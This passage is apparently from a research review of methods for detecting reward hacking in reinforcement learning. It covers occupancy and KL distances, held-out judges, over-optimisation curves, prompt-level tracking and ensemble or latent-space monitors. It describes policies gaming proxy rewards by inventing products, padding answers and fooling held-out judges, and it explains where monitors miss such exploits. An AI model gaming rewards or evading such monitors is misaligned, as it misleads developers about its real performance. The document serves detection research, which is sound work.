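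Occupancy distance also limits how much the returns of two policies can differ. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the return is the discounted average reward, the difference is at most the sum of |μ₁ − μ₂| over all states and actions. This holds for any reward function, including a true reward that nobody can write down. If the sum is 0.05, the policy's true return can't be more than 0.05 below the trusted policy's. The comparable guarantee for action probabilities is weaker by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. A small occupancy distance is therefore evidence that little has gone wrong, but a large one could mean the policy is much worse or much better than the trusted one.

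Realistic environments have too many states to count, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's. When that network is well trained, its average score on the new policy's data approximates the KL divergence between the two policies' occupancies.

They tested both distances during training, which Polynomaly does not do. They divided each run into ten segments and counted a segment as exploitation if the policy had a higher proxy reward than the trusted policy but a lower true reward. Three of the environments come from Pan and colleagues, with the insulin task's two rewards swapped so that cost is the proxy and health is the true reward.

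| Environment | AUROC of occupancy distance | AUROC of action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 100% | 89% |
| Merging traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Insulin | 99% | 79% |
| Epidemic | 94% | 82% |

Occupancy distance scores best in every comparison, and these numbers are far better than Polynomaly's. Some of that gap probably comes from the test. The segments come from all of the training runs, including runs with a heavy penalty for leaving the trusted policy. The penalty keeps those runs close to the trusted policy and they rarely exploit anything, so they are easy negatives. Distance and exploitation also both tend to grow as an unpenalised run goes on, so the step counter might score well too. The label is also late, because a policy that first improves on the trusted policy and then starts exploiting counts as healthy until it has lost the whole gain. The test shows that occupancy distance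 can recognise established exploitation in these environments, but it doesn't show whether distance can predict exploitation, because it measures both in the same segment.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some evidence about sudden jumps in distance. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with a range of penalties, then, without looking at the true reward, chose the penalty at which the distance dropped most sharply. If exploiting policies are far from the trusted one and honest policies are close, that drop should mark the border between them. With action distance, the chosen penalty gave a policy worse than the trusted one in all four environments. With occupancy distance over states and actions, it gave a better policy in three. In the insulin task, the policy did much worse than the trusted one, with a true reward of about −182,000 against −73,000. A jump in occupancy distance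 is therefore informative but not reliable. The experiment also measured jumps between separate runs, not between steps of one run.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Correlated Proxies*, relates the distance to how much the proxy reward has gained. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over what the trusted policy does, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

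true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

χ² is another measure of how far the occupancies differ. To compute it, take everything the new policy does, average how many times more often it does each thing than the trusted policy did, and subtract 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing, since the bound is then −0.125.

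Checking whether the proxy has gained enough to justify the distance is more useful for a monitor than checking whether the distance is large. The developer can estimate r before training by measuring the true reward on a sample of the trusted policy's rollouts. But χ² is extremely sensitive to rare behaviour. If an exploit goes from 0.01% to 1% of the policy's behaviour and nothing else changes, χ² is already about 0.98. If the policy does something that the trusted policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A new exploit can cause this, but so can a new skill.

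### KL divergence from the starting model

With language models, the usual trusted policy is the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the usual distance is the KL divergence from it. At each point in a response, with h for the text so far, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines it as

KL = Σ π(a | h) ln(π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)),

where the sum covers every possible next token a (a word or part of a word), π is the current policy and π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Adding this up along a response and averaging over responses gives the distance for the whole policy.

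Many training runs already compute this distance, because they subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves this penalty out. In that case, a developer can still log the distance by running the frozen copy over the rollouts. Charts of over-optimisation use the distance as their horizontal axis, where it only has to show how far training has moved the policy, but an alarm has to distinguish one kind of movement from another.

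The case for using KL divergence is strongest when the scorer is a trained reward model. Such a model is less accurate on text unlike its training data, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes exploitation getting worse as the policy drifts away from that data. A rising KL divergence then means the model is scoring text less like the data it was trained on. The argument doesn't apply to unit tests, which have no training data. A run_tests() function that passes everything produces a false pass even if the rest of the program is ordinary.

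Even for a learned scorer, KL divergence is a poor way to catch a rare exploit early. Take the earlier example in which an exploit starts at 0.01% of rollouts and its odds grow tenfold every 25 steps. If nothing else about the responses changes, the KL divergence over whole responses grows like this:

| Training step | Share of rollouts that exploit | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
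| 25 | 0.1% | 0.001 nats |
| 50 | 1% | 0.04 nats |
| 75 | 9% | 0.53 nats |
| 100 | 50% | 3.9 nats |

In a real run, ordinary learning also moves the policy away from the frozen copy. If it shifts the policy by just 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token response accumulates 0.5 nats, about as much as the exploit adds when it has reached 9% of rollouts. Below that share, the background shift hides the exploit. Measuring the distance from a recent checkpoint instead doesn't help much, because that distance reflects how fast the policy is changing. In this example, the exploit contributes most to that speed when its share is 50%, about 25 times as much as at 1%, so the alarm would be strongest during the onset rather than before it.

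The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes KL tracking as the default in alignment work and argues that KL treats all deviations alike, so a policy can adopt a simple trick such as a flattering tone while barely changing the total KL. It also reports that severe over-optimisation routinely occurs under strict KL limits.

Part of the signal may be recoverable from individual tokens. Suppose a response turns to the exploit at one token, whose probability has risen from 0.01% under the starting model to 50% under the current policy. The log-ratio at that token is about 8.5 nats, but averaged over 500 tokens it adds only 0.017. The rest of the text may well be likely under the starting model too, since it continues what is already there. Logging the largest log-ratio in each response as well as the average would make such turns easier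 to spot, for the same reason that the range worked better than the mean in the epidemic task. The largest log-ratio would also be high for harmless but unusual words, so it seems more useful for choosing which rollouts to read than for triggering an alarm.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for current training methods, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy when the policy gives a single response to a prompt. They add that this depends on strict assumptions, which seldom hold in other settings. An agent that runs commands and edits files also changes things outside its own text, so it may make more sense to compare outcomes, such as how often each policy modifies a test file. However, choosing which outcomes to count again requires partly guessing the exploit.

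The distance will probably work less well as an alarm if the developer also uses it as a penalty, because training then favours exploits that keep the distance small. Pan and colleagues noted that their own detectors would likewise need to withstand deliberate evasion if they became part of the training objective.

### Comparing the kind of change

Two papers from 2026 try to distinguish new behaviour from general drift. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the asymmetry of KL divergence. KL(policy ‖ trusted) averages over what the new policy does, so it is large when the new policy has started doing something the trusted policy almost never did. KL(trusted ‖ policy) barely changes, because it averages over what the trusted policy does, and the new policy still does nearly all of that.

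In the paper's example, the trusted policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new policy keeps 95% of this distribution and moves 5% to a second bump centred at 6. KL(policy ‖ trusted) is then about 0.70 and KL(trusted ‖ policy) about 0.05, a ratio of 14. If the whole distribution shifts instead, the two divergences are equal and the ratio is 1. When both changes happen together, the shift brings the ratio closer to 1, but the difference between the divergences only falls from 0.65 to 0.63 for a shift of a full standard deviation.

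This makes the difference a more promising alarm than either number alone. A monitor can compute it by sampling from both models and having each score the other's text. However, the ratio also shifts when the variety of the policy's outputs changes, as the paper acknowledges. A useful new skill produces a second bump just as an exploit does. The analysis also treats outputs as points on a line, a simplification that doesn't hold for language models.

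In a preliminary workshop paper, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) look at the parameters instead. For each weight matrix, they subtract the starting values from the current ones and use singular value decomposition to extract the main direction of the change. They then compare that direction at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means no change of direction. In a run with a loophole in the prompt, it was roughly 0.2 lower in nearly every type of matrix, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

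The loophole run changed direction after its early steps, which fits the idea that exploitation is a different kind of learning rather than more of the same. But its proxy reward had already levelled off near 0.9 by about step 50, so a comparison that needs step 80 comes too late for an early warning. A live version would compare each new checkpoint with step 20 to check whether the direction changes before the exploit spreads. The run also had a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.001, but exploitation still took over. The true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data.

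There is better evidence that the direction matters for prevention. The researchers took the main directions from a short period of supervised training on clean data and restricted later updates to them. With updates restricted to a single direction, the policy did not reach the same level of exploitation within 400 steps, and its true reward was still 0.514 after two passes. The clean directions therefore leave out much of what is needed for the exploit, though this result doesn't establish how early a monitor could detect a run leaving them.

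None of these distances has been tested over repeated runs, as an early warning needs to be. Some suitable data comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a model in eight settings with a secret bonus. Six settings led to exploitation, which began between step 68 and step 478, and two did not. Their main comparison of detectors covers only language models that read the logs. Adding the KL divergence in both directions would require the saved checkpoints and a frozen copy of the starting model, and would show whether the distance rises before exploitation begins or only at the same time. One run per setting would still be too few to estimate how often such an alarm fails.

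## Compare the training reward with a held-out measure

A policy's distance from a trusted one shows how much it has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse. The most direct way to find out is to score its rollouts with a held-out measure. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the policy is probably earning reward without doing more of what the designer wants.

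Both scores should come from the same rollouts. Developers often run held-out evaluations on new prompts, and a policy can do worse there just because the prompts are less familiar. Yang and colleagues had their training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers. In a run on scientific questions with their largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points at step 600. The training judge's score on the same answers kept rising, so unfamiliar questions alone can't explain the drop.

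The idea comes from supervised learning, where developers keep test data separate from training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes splitting a set of human preference comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. One model provided the reward for training the policy, and the other scored the policy as training progressed. The paper warns that both models may fail on the same responses, so this test is not conclusive.

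### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can optimise a proxy before the true reward declines. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of the larger model's comparisons between pairs of responses.

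Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the best. The KL divergence from the original policy is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward gained over the original policy closely followed

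R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines how much true reward the first bit of optimisation brings, and β determines how quickly the returns shrink. Both are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

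The following table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gain is in standard deviations of the true reward.

| d | KL divergence | Responses to choose from (n) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.6 nats | 12 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.75 | 14.1 nats | 3.5 million | 0.94 |
| 5 | 25 nats | 200 billion | 0 |

The first 12 responses produce three quarters of the largest possible gain. The decline is just as steep in d, but best-of-n sampling would need an impractically large number of responses to reach the end of it. Reinforcement learning can go much further. In the runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time.

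Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000. This predicted the curve's shape, not the onset in a single run. A monitor could try to use the formula to forecast a run's peak from early measurements. Dividing the gain by d gives α − βd, a straight line, so two measurements are enough to estimate the peak. In the example, the gains at d = 1 and d = 1.5 are 0.80 and 1.05, which correctly puts the peak at d = 2.5. But such a forecast needs a very precise held-out score, because a second measurement that is 0.05 too high moves the estimate to 3.5, and one that is 0.05 too low moves it to 2.0.

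It is easier to watch the slope of the held-out score plotted against the proxy score, which shows how much real improvement each extra point of proxy reward still brings. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and that the two optimisation methods looked more alike on this plot than when compared by KL divergence. On the best-of-n curve, the slope has halved by the time the policy has made three quarters of its possible gain, so flattening can give some warning before the held-out score declines.

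A growing gap between the scores is weaker evidence, because random errors in the proxy are enough to produce one. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimising the proxy then selects partly for lucky noise, and

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. The gap between the two widens as the proxy rises, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls they observed mainly to the policy's drift away from the proxy's training data.

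The curves describe gradual decline, so they can't be relied on to predict a sudden switch. If a policy discovers an exploit at step 500, a curve fitted to the first 400 steps won't reflect it. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating the curves, since more capable policies might manipulate the proxy and break the trend.

### What later work has confirmed or changed

Researchers have also seen the true score rise and then fall in many other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports this pattern for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found it with language-model judges that give a score without reasoning first, and using larger judges only delayed the fall.

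The KL divergence at which the true reward peaks is harder to predict. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggested that a developer might find a safe KL divergence on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a less regular pattern for a training method that doesn't constrain the policy to stay close to a reference model. At similar KL divergences, a policy with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimised, while policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not collapsed. A KL divergence that was safe in one run is therefore a poor alarm threshold for the next.

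The amount of preference data also matters. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from an idealised model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the true gain is at most

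σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain because the policy hasn't moved far. The second limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K passes the second term, moving further can't raise the limit. Doubling the useful distance takes roughly the square of the data, for instance a million comparisons instead of a thousand.

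Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, but ln M itself explained 99.0%, and the statistical test couldn't distinguish the two. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less so. For a monitor, the bigger limitation is that the fits describe the height of the peak, not where it occurs, and that the bound levels off where real curves fall. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training any policies.

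Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more practical measure. They trained models against lists of criteria and had three strong judges from different companies check the results every 25 steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept and calculated the share that all three other judges rejected. This share covers only recent changes, so old errors don't dilute it. With a weak training judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

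Even a harmless run will have some rejections, because a judge's random mistakes are especially common among its newly accepted criteria. An increase in rejections is therefore more informative than their level. The training reward gave no warning in these experiments, because in every run it peaked at or just before the final checkpoint, even when the panel's score had been declining for some time.

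### Following individual prompts

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) followed each prompt from one checkpoint to the next to look for failures that an average over prompts would hide. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Abahana trained them on conversation prompts with several versions of reinforcement learning and with DPO. Two language models, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 10.

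Each case in the analysis is one prompt's change between two neighbouring checkpoints. With 64 prompts and 30 pairs of checkpoints, there are 1,920 cases. Abahana classifies them by the direction in which the learned reward and the first judge's score moved:

| Learned reward | First judge's score | Abahana's label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
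| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one of the two changed | | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks the 75 cases in which the two judges moved in opposite directions.

Some of the reward hacking cases are convincing. In one, an early response to a question about tax software named real products, but a later response recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward went up, while the judges' scores dropped from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

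The label was most common, at 14.5% of cases, in the setting without a KL penalty. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered this to about 11%, but the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero. In 3 of 12 settings, checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. Abahana considers this the paper's strongest methodological result.

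The counts suggest that much of this is noise. Exploitation should make the learned reward rise while the judge's score falls, which happened 127 times. But the reverse happened 122 times, and there is no similar reason to expect it. Scattering the 127 reward hacking cases at random over the 64 prompts would leave about 38 prompts with two or more. Abahana reports that 38 prompts had repeated cases, and treats this as evidence that failures concentrate on certain prompts.

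The data include a rough measure of the judges' noise. In four of the DPO and reference-model settings, the judges' average scores moved in opposite directions between two checkpoints at which the average learned reward was identical to within 0.00000001. Most likely, the responses hadn't changed and the judges scored them differently the second time. If the responses were the same throughout these settings, the first judge gave the same text a different score in 94 of 512 cases, or 18%.

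The evidence from the three settings with hidden failures therefore looks weaker. One has a single reward hacking case among 128. Another has 19 among 256, and 19 cases of the reverse. The third has 12 among 128, and 9 of the reverse. Following individual prompts is still useful because an average can hide a local failure, but a monitor should score each response several times, or sample several responses per prompt, before treating a single drop as exploitation.

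### Forecasting the next drop

Abahana also tried to predict which cases would be labelled as reward hacking from information available at the earlier checkpoint. The inputs were the learned reward, both judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty, the KL divergence, and measures of the response's length, variety and repetition. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the cases had an AUROC of 82% on the remaining 30%.

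The test set had 576 cases, of which 38 were reward hacking. The model caught 30 of them but raised about 150 false alarms, so its precision was only 17%. As Abahana says, this could help decide which prompts to review first. A reviewer who read only the flagged cases would read about a third of the set and find about four fifths of the labelled reward hacking. Because most of the alarms were false, an alarm would not be a good reason to stop a run.

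The test is also easier than a real forecast, because Abahana assigned cases to the training and test sets at random. Cases from the same prompt and run therefore appear in both. Neighbouring cases even share a response, since one interval ends where the next begins. A model can do well by learning patterns specific to particular prompts or runs, which wouldn't help with a new run.

The difference between settings may account for much of the score. The DPO and reference settings have no reward hacking in 512 cases, while the setting without a KL penalty has it in 37 of 256. Ranking all 1,920 cases only by how common reward hacking was in their setting would give an AUROC of about 75%. The model didn't receive the name of the setting, but inputs such as KL divergence probably give some indication of it. Abahana acknowledges the problem with the split and recommends testing on whole prompts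 and runs that the model hasn't seen.

Regression to the mean probably explains some of the rest. When a score is partly luck, an unusually high one tends to be followed by a lower one. Suppose a judge scores each response 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The next score is lower two times in three after a 4, and never after a 2. Predicting drops from the previous score alone would have an AUROC of 83%, even though the policy isn't changing.

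The fitted model's coefficients have the signs that this would produce. The previous score from the first judge has by far the largest coefficient, and it is positive, so a high score predicts reward hacking. The coefficient for the previous learned reward is negative, so a low reward predicts it too. The label requires the judge's score to fall and the learned reward to rise, which would happen by chance most often when the judge's score starts high and the learned reward starts low. Real exploitation could produce the same signs, so they don't prove that the forecast reflects only chance.

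Two tests could separate these explanations. The first is to predict the reverse label, where the judge's score rises and the learned reward falls. If a model predicts this harmless pattern equally well, it is mostly predicting regression to the mean. The second is to score each earlier response twice, using one score as an input and the other to calculate the change. This removes the effect of the judge's noise, but a response can also be unusually good by luck, and averaging that out would require several rollouts per prompt. Until someone tries such tests on unseen runs, Abahana's result is weak evidence that exploitation can be forecast.

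### Noise and delay

The held-out score is usually too expensive to compute at every step. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much per token for the stronger judge as for the training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps. Small samples delay the warning further, because a developer has to wait until a decline is large enough to distinguish from chance.

In the earlier example, an exploit reaches 1% of rollouts at step 50, 9% at step 75 and 50% at step 100. Suppose the exploit lowers a response's score by 50 points on a 100-point held-out scale, and the change in a prompt's score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average change is about 0.95 points, so the 0.5-point drop at step 50 is too small to detect, but the drop of about 4.5 points at step 75 is clear. With evaluations every 20 steps, the drop is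 detected at step 80, only 20 steps before half of the rollouts contain the exploit. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 points and even the 4.5-point drop is doubtful. With any number of prompts, a 5-point improvement in the honest responses over the same period would offset that drop.

Counting rollouts with a high proxy reward and a low held-out score is more sensitive than comparing averages, provided the held-out measure is rarely wrong. Thorough code tests, like the complete set that Beigi and colleagues held back, would flag about ten programs in 1,000 if the exploit rate were 1%. Language-model judges disagree too often for this method to work. In the medical runs with a weak training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel already rejected 39% of newly accepted criteria at the first comparison, so an extra 1% would not stand out from ordinary disagreements.

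### Errors that both measures share

Gao and colleagues' experiment is a best case, because their held-out measure was the true reward by definition. In a real run, the held-out measure is another imperfect proxy, so comparing it with the training reward can't reveal errors the two share. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to real training.

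A held-out score can also overstate improvement if it shares errors with the proxy. To extend their noise model slightly, suppose both scores contain the true reward and the same shared error, and each also has its own independent error. If all of these have equal variance, optimising the proxy until it rises by 3 points raises the held-out score by 2 points on average and the true reward by only 1. Comparing the two scores correctly reveals that the proxy exaggerates the gain, but the held-out gain is still twice the real improvement. The shared error could also grow as the policy learns to exploit it, and then the held-out score would rise while the true reward fell.

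A policy can also exploit the held-out judge, and this has happened with strong judges. When Liu and colleagues used training judges that reason before scoring, the policies learned misleading responses that also scored highly with the held-out judge, so the usual gap between training reward and held-out score never appeared. The held-out score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A sudden improvement is therefore also a reason to read some of the responses.

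Using judges from different companies doesn't help if they all apply the same flawed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues took a model trained with their stronger training judge and compared its medical answers with those of the original model. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the list of criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things a response should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. A useful held-out measure should therefore use different criteria from the proxy as well as different judges.

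### When judges disagree

Disagreement between held-out judges can be a warning, but small disagreements are often meaningless. In Abahana's data, the two judges' averages moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 intervals between checkpoints, or 45%. Averages that moved at random would do this about half the time. If both averages must move by more than 0.1 points to count, only one of the 14 disagreements remains. A monitor should set a minimum size for a disagreement and estimate the noise by scoring an unchanged checkpoint twice.

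Large, consistent disagreements like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found deserve more attention, and averaging the judges' scores would hide them. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as wrongly accepted only if all three judges rejected it, which avoids many false alarms but misses exploits that fool even one judge. Raising an alarm when any judge objects would catch more of these exploits but cause more false alarms. Logging each judge's score separately lets the developer apply either rule later.

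### Keeping the measure independent

A held-out measure gradually stops being independent when developers use its score to stop runs, choose checkpoints and change training recipes. These decisions select for policies that score well on the measure, including policies that do so for the wrong reasons.

Choosing a checkpoint is a mild form of this. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 1 point, the best-looking one will appear about 1.9 points better than it is. Picking one of 20 options also conveys at most 4.3 bits about the measure, far less than training on thousands of its scores would. But this information accumulates when a team compares hundreds of recipes on the same evaluation, and an exploit that the measure can't detect may remain after every round of selection.

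The held-out measure can also lose its independence before the run begins. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on the held-out judge's reasoning. When they trained judges without copying that reasoning, the held-out score again rose and then fell. Copying the reasoning made the training judge better on ordinary benchmarks, but it also made that judge's weaknesses more useful for fooling the held-out judge.

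Developers can protect the held-out measure without ignoring its alarms, which are useful only if someone acts on them. They can use one held-out measure for alarms and decisions during the run and reserve another, with different prompts and a different kind of grading, to check the chosen checkpoint once at the end. If the first measure shows an improvement that the second doesn't, developers need to replace the first before the next run.

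## Test the evaluator when no held-out measure exists

Some developers have no second measure to hold out. All of their human comparisons may have gone into one reward model, or a stronger judge may cost too much to run. They can still look for signs that their evaluator has become unreliable on the responses it now receives.

### Disagreement among reward models

One option is to train several reward models on the same human comparisons, changing only the random seed, and have all of them score each response. The shared comparisons keep their scores similar on familiar text, but each model extrapolates differently on unfamiliar text, so growing disagreement suggests that the policy has moved to responses the data don't cover. Disagreement is one way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, which Abahana used as an input when forecasting drops in quality.

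If K models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, their mean and variance are

m = (1/K) Σ rₖ and v = (1/K) Σ (rₖ − m)².

The scores first need a common zero. A reward model learns only from the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to both has no effect on training. Two models could therefore agree on every comparison and still have a large variance between their scores. Subtracting each model's score for a fixed reference response from its other scores for that prompt removes this offset.

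Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the variance as a penalty. Their policy earned the mean score minus a multiple of the variance, so it gained little from responses that only some of the models liked. In simulations modelled on those of Gao and colleagues, this reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Invented scores from five models show how the penalty works, and how it can fail:

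| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Exploit that fools three models | 0.4, 0.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.98 |

The last row could realistically occur because the models share their training data. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of length. People often prefer more detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Every model trained on those comparisons can learn the same error, and a policy that pads its answers then gets higher scores from all of them. Adding more models gives a better estimate of how much they differ, but an error they all share doesn't affect the variance.

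*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their models also differed in pretraining, a language model's initial training on general text, than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate exploitation, because all the models made similar mistakes on some kinds of response.

There is less evidence on disagreement as an alarm. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) includes it as a baseline on 1,200 human-labelled responses, where it had 67.3% precision and 70.2% recall, for an F-1 of 0.687. Flagging every response would give an F-1 of about 0.3, so disagreement is informative. But the paper describes this baseline as disagreement among reward models in one table and as an ensemble of judges in another. The test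 also measures only how well disagreement classifies individual responses, not how early it warns of proxy exploitation.

### Outliers in a reward model's internal representation

A single reward model can also give a warning, if its internal representation puts exploits in a different place from ordinary responses. The InfoRM reward model first turns a response into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and then computes the score from that vector alone. With X for the text, S for the vector and Y for which response people preferred, training maximises

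I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The first term favours vectors that predict people's preferences, and the second penalises vectors that retain any other information about the text. Miao and colleagues got the best results with 128 numbers per vector and β = 0.1.

Their cluster separation index measures how far the policy's responses have moved in this space. At each checkpoint, the monitor encodes a sample of responses from the current policy and another from the starting model. It groups the current policy's vectors with a standard clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, and measures the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster Cᵢ to the nearest response from the starting model. The index is

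CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| dᵢ,

where |Cᵢ| is the number of responses in the cluster. If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 590. The index is a sum, so the sample size has to stay the same throughout the run.

The index could miss an exploit for two reasons. DBSCAN gives all isolated points the same "noise" label, and the published pseudocode treats them as one cluster, so outliers in opposite directions can average out to a centre near the ordinary responses. The index also measures distance to the nearest response from the starting model. If that model already used the exploit occasionally, the exploit could become dominant while its responses stay close to a starting response.

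To test the index, Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on an ordinary reward model and encoded its responses with InfoRM. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Most of the responses that GPT-4 marked as showing common failures, such as excessive caution and meaningless repetition, were also outliers. The jump coincided with the appearance of the outliers, as expected, because the index measures outliers. Miao and colleagues did not use a separate measure of quality to date the onset of over-optimisation, so the experiment can't establish a lead time, and they acknowledge that the method has "some latency". They repeated the measurement on sixteen datasets, but these supplied different prompts, apparently for the same training runs. The evidence therefore supports using the index to detect over-optimisation more than it supports using it to forecast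 over-optimisation.

They also propose, but do not test, a rule for stopping a run. The rule divides the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and stops training when the ratio exceeds 10. It would detect a sudden jump but never a steady rise. If each change were twice the previous one, the rule would not stop training until the eleventh change, which is about 1,000 times the first.

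The method also needs InfoRM's latent space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably correspond to bad responses. A developer can still train the policy on an ordinary reward model, as in this experiment, but also has to train an InfoRM for monitoring.

A follow-up, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the clusters with a statistical test. For each response with latent vector s, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

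D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where μ is the average of the starting model's vectors and Σ is their covariance. This measures distance relative to how much the starting model's responses normally vary in that direction. If those vectors follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution too, and the monitor can flag any response so distant that only 1% of the starting model's responses would be further away. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

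This is easier to interpret than the cluster index because the monitor should flag about 1% of the starting model's responses, or about 10 in a sample of 1,000, give or take 3. If an exploit reached 1% of responses and every instance were an outlier, the count would double to about 20, which is just large enough to notice. But general drift also raises the count. If training shifted every response by 0.35 standard deviations on each of 128 uncorrelated dimensions, the monitor would flag about 9% of them even without an exploit. The paper reports that, across four language models and fifteen datasets, normal responses stay close to the starting model's and exploits do not. It presents the measure as a way to gauge how severe exploitation is when adjusting settings or deciding whether to stop a run, not as a forecast.

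### How the Evaluator Stress Test works

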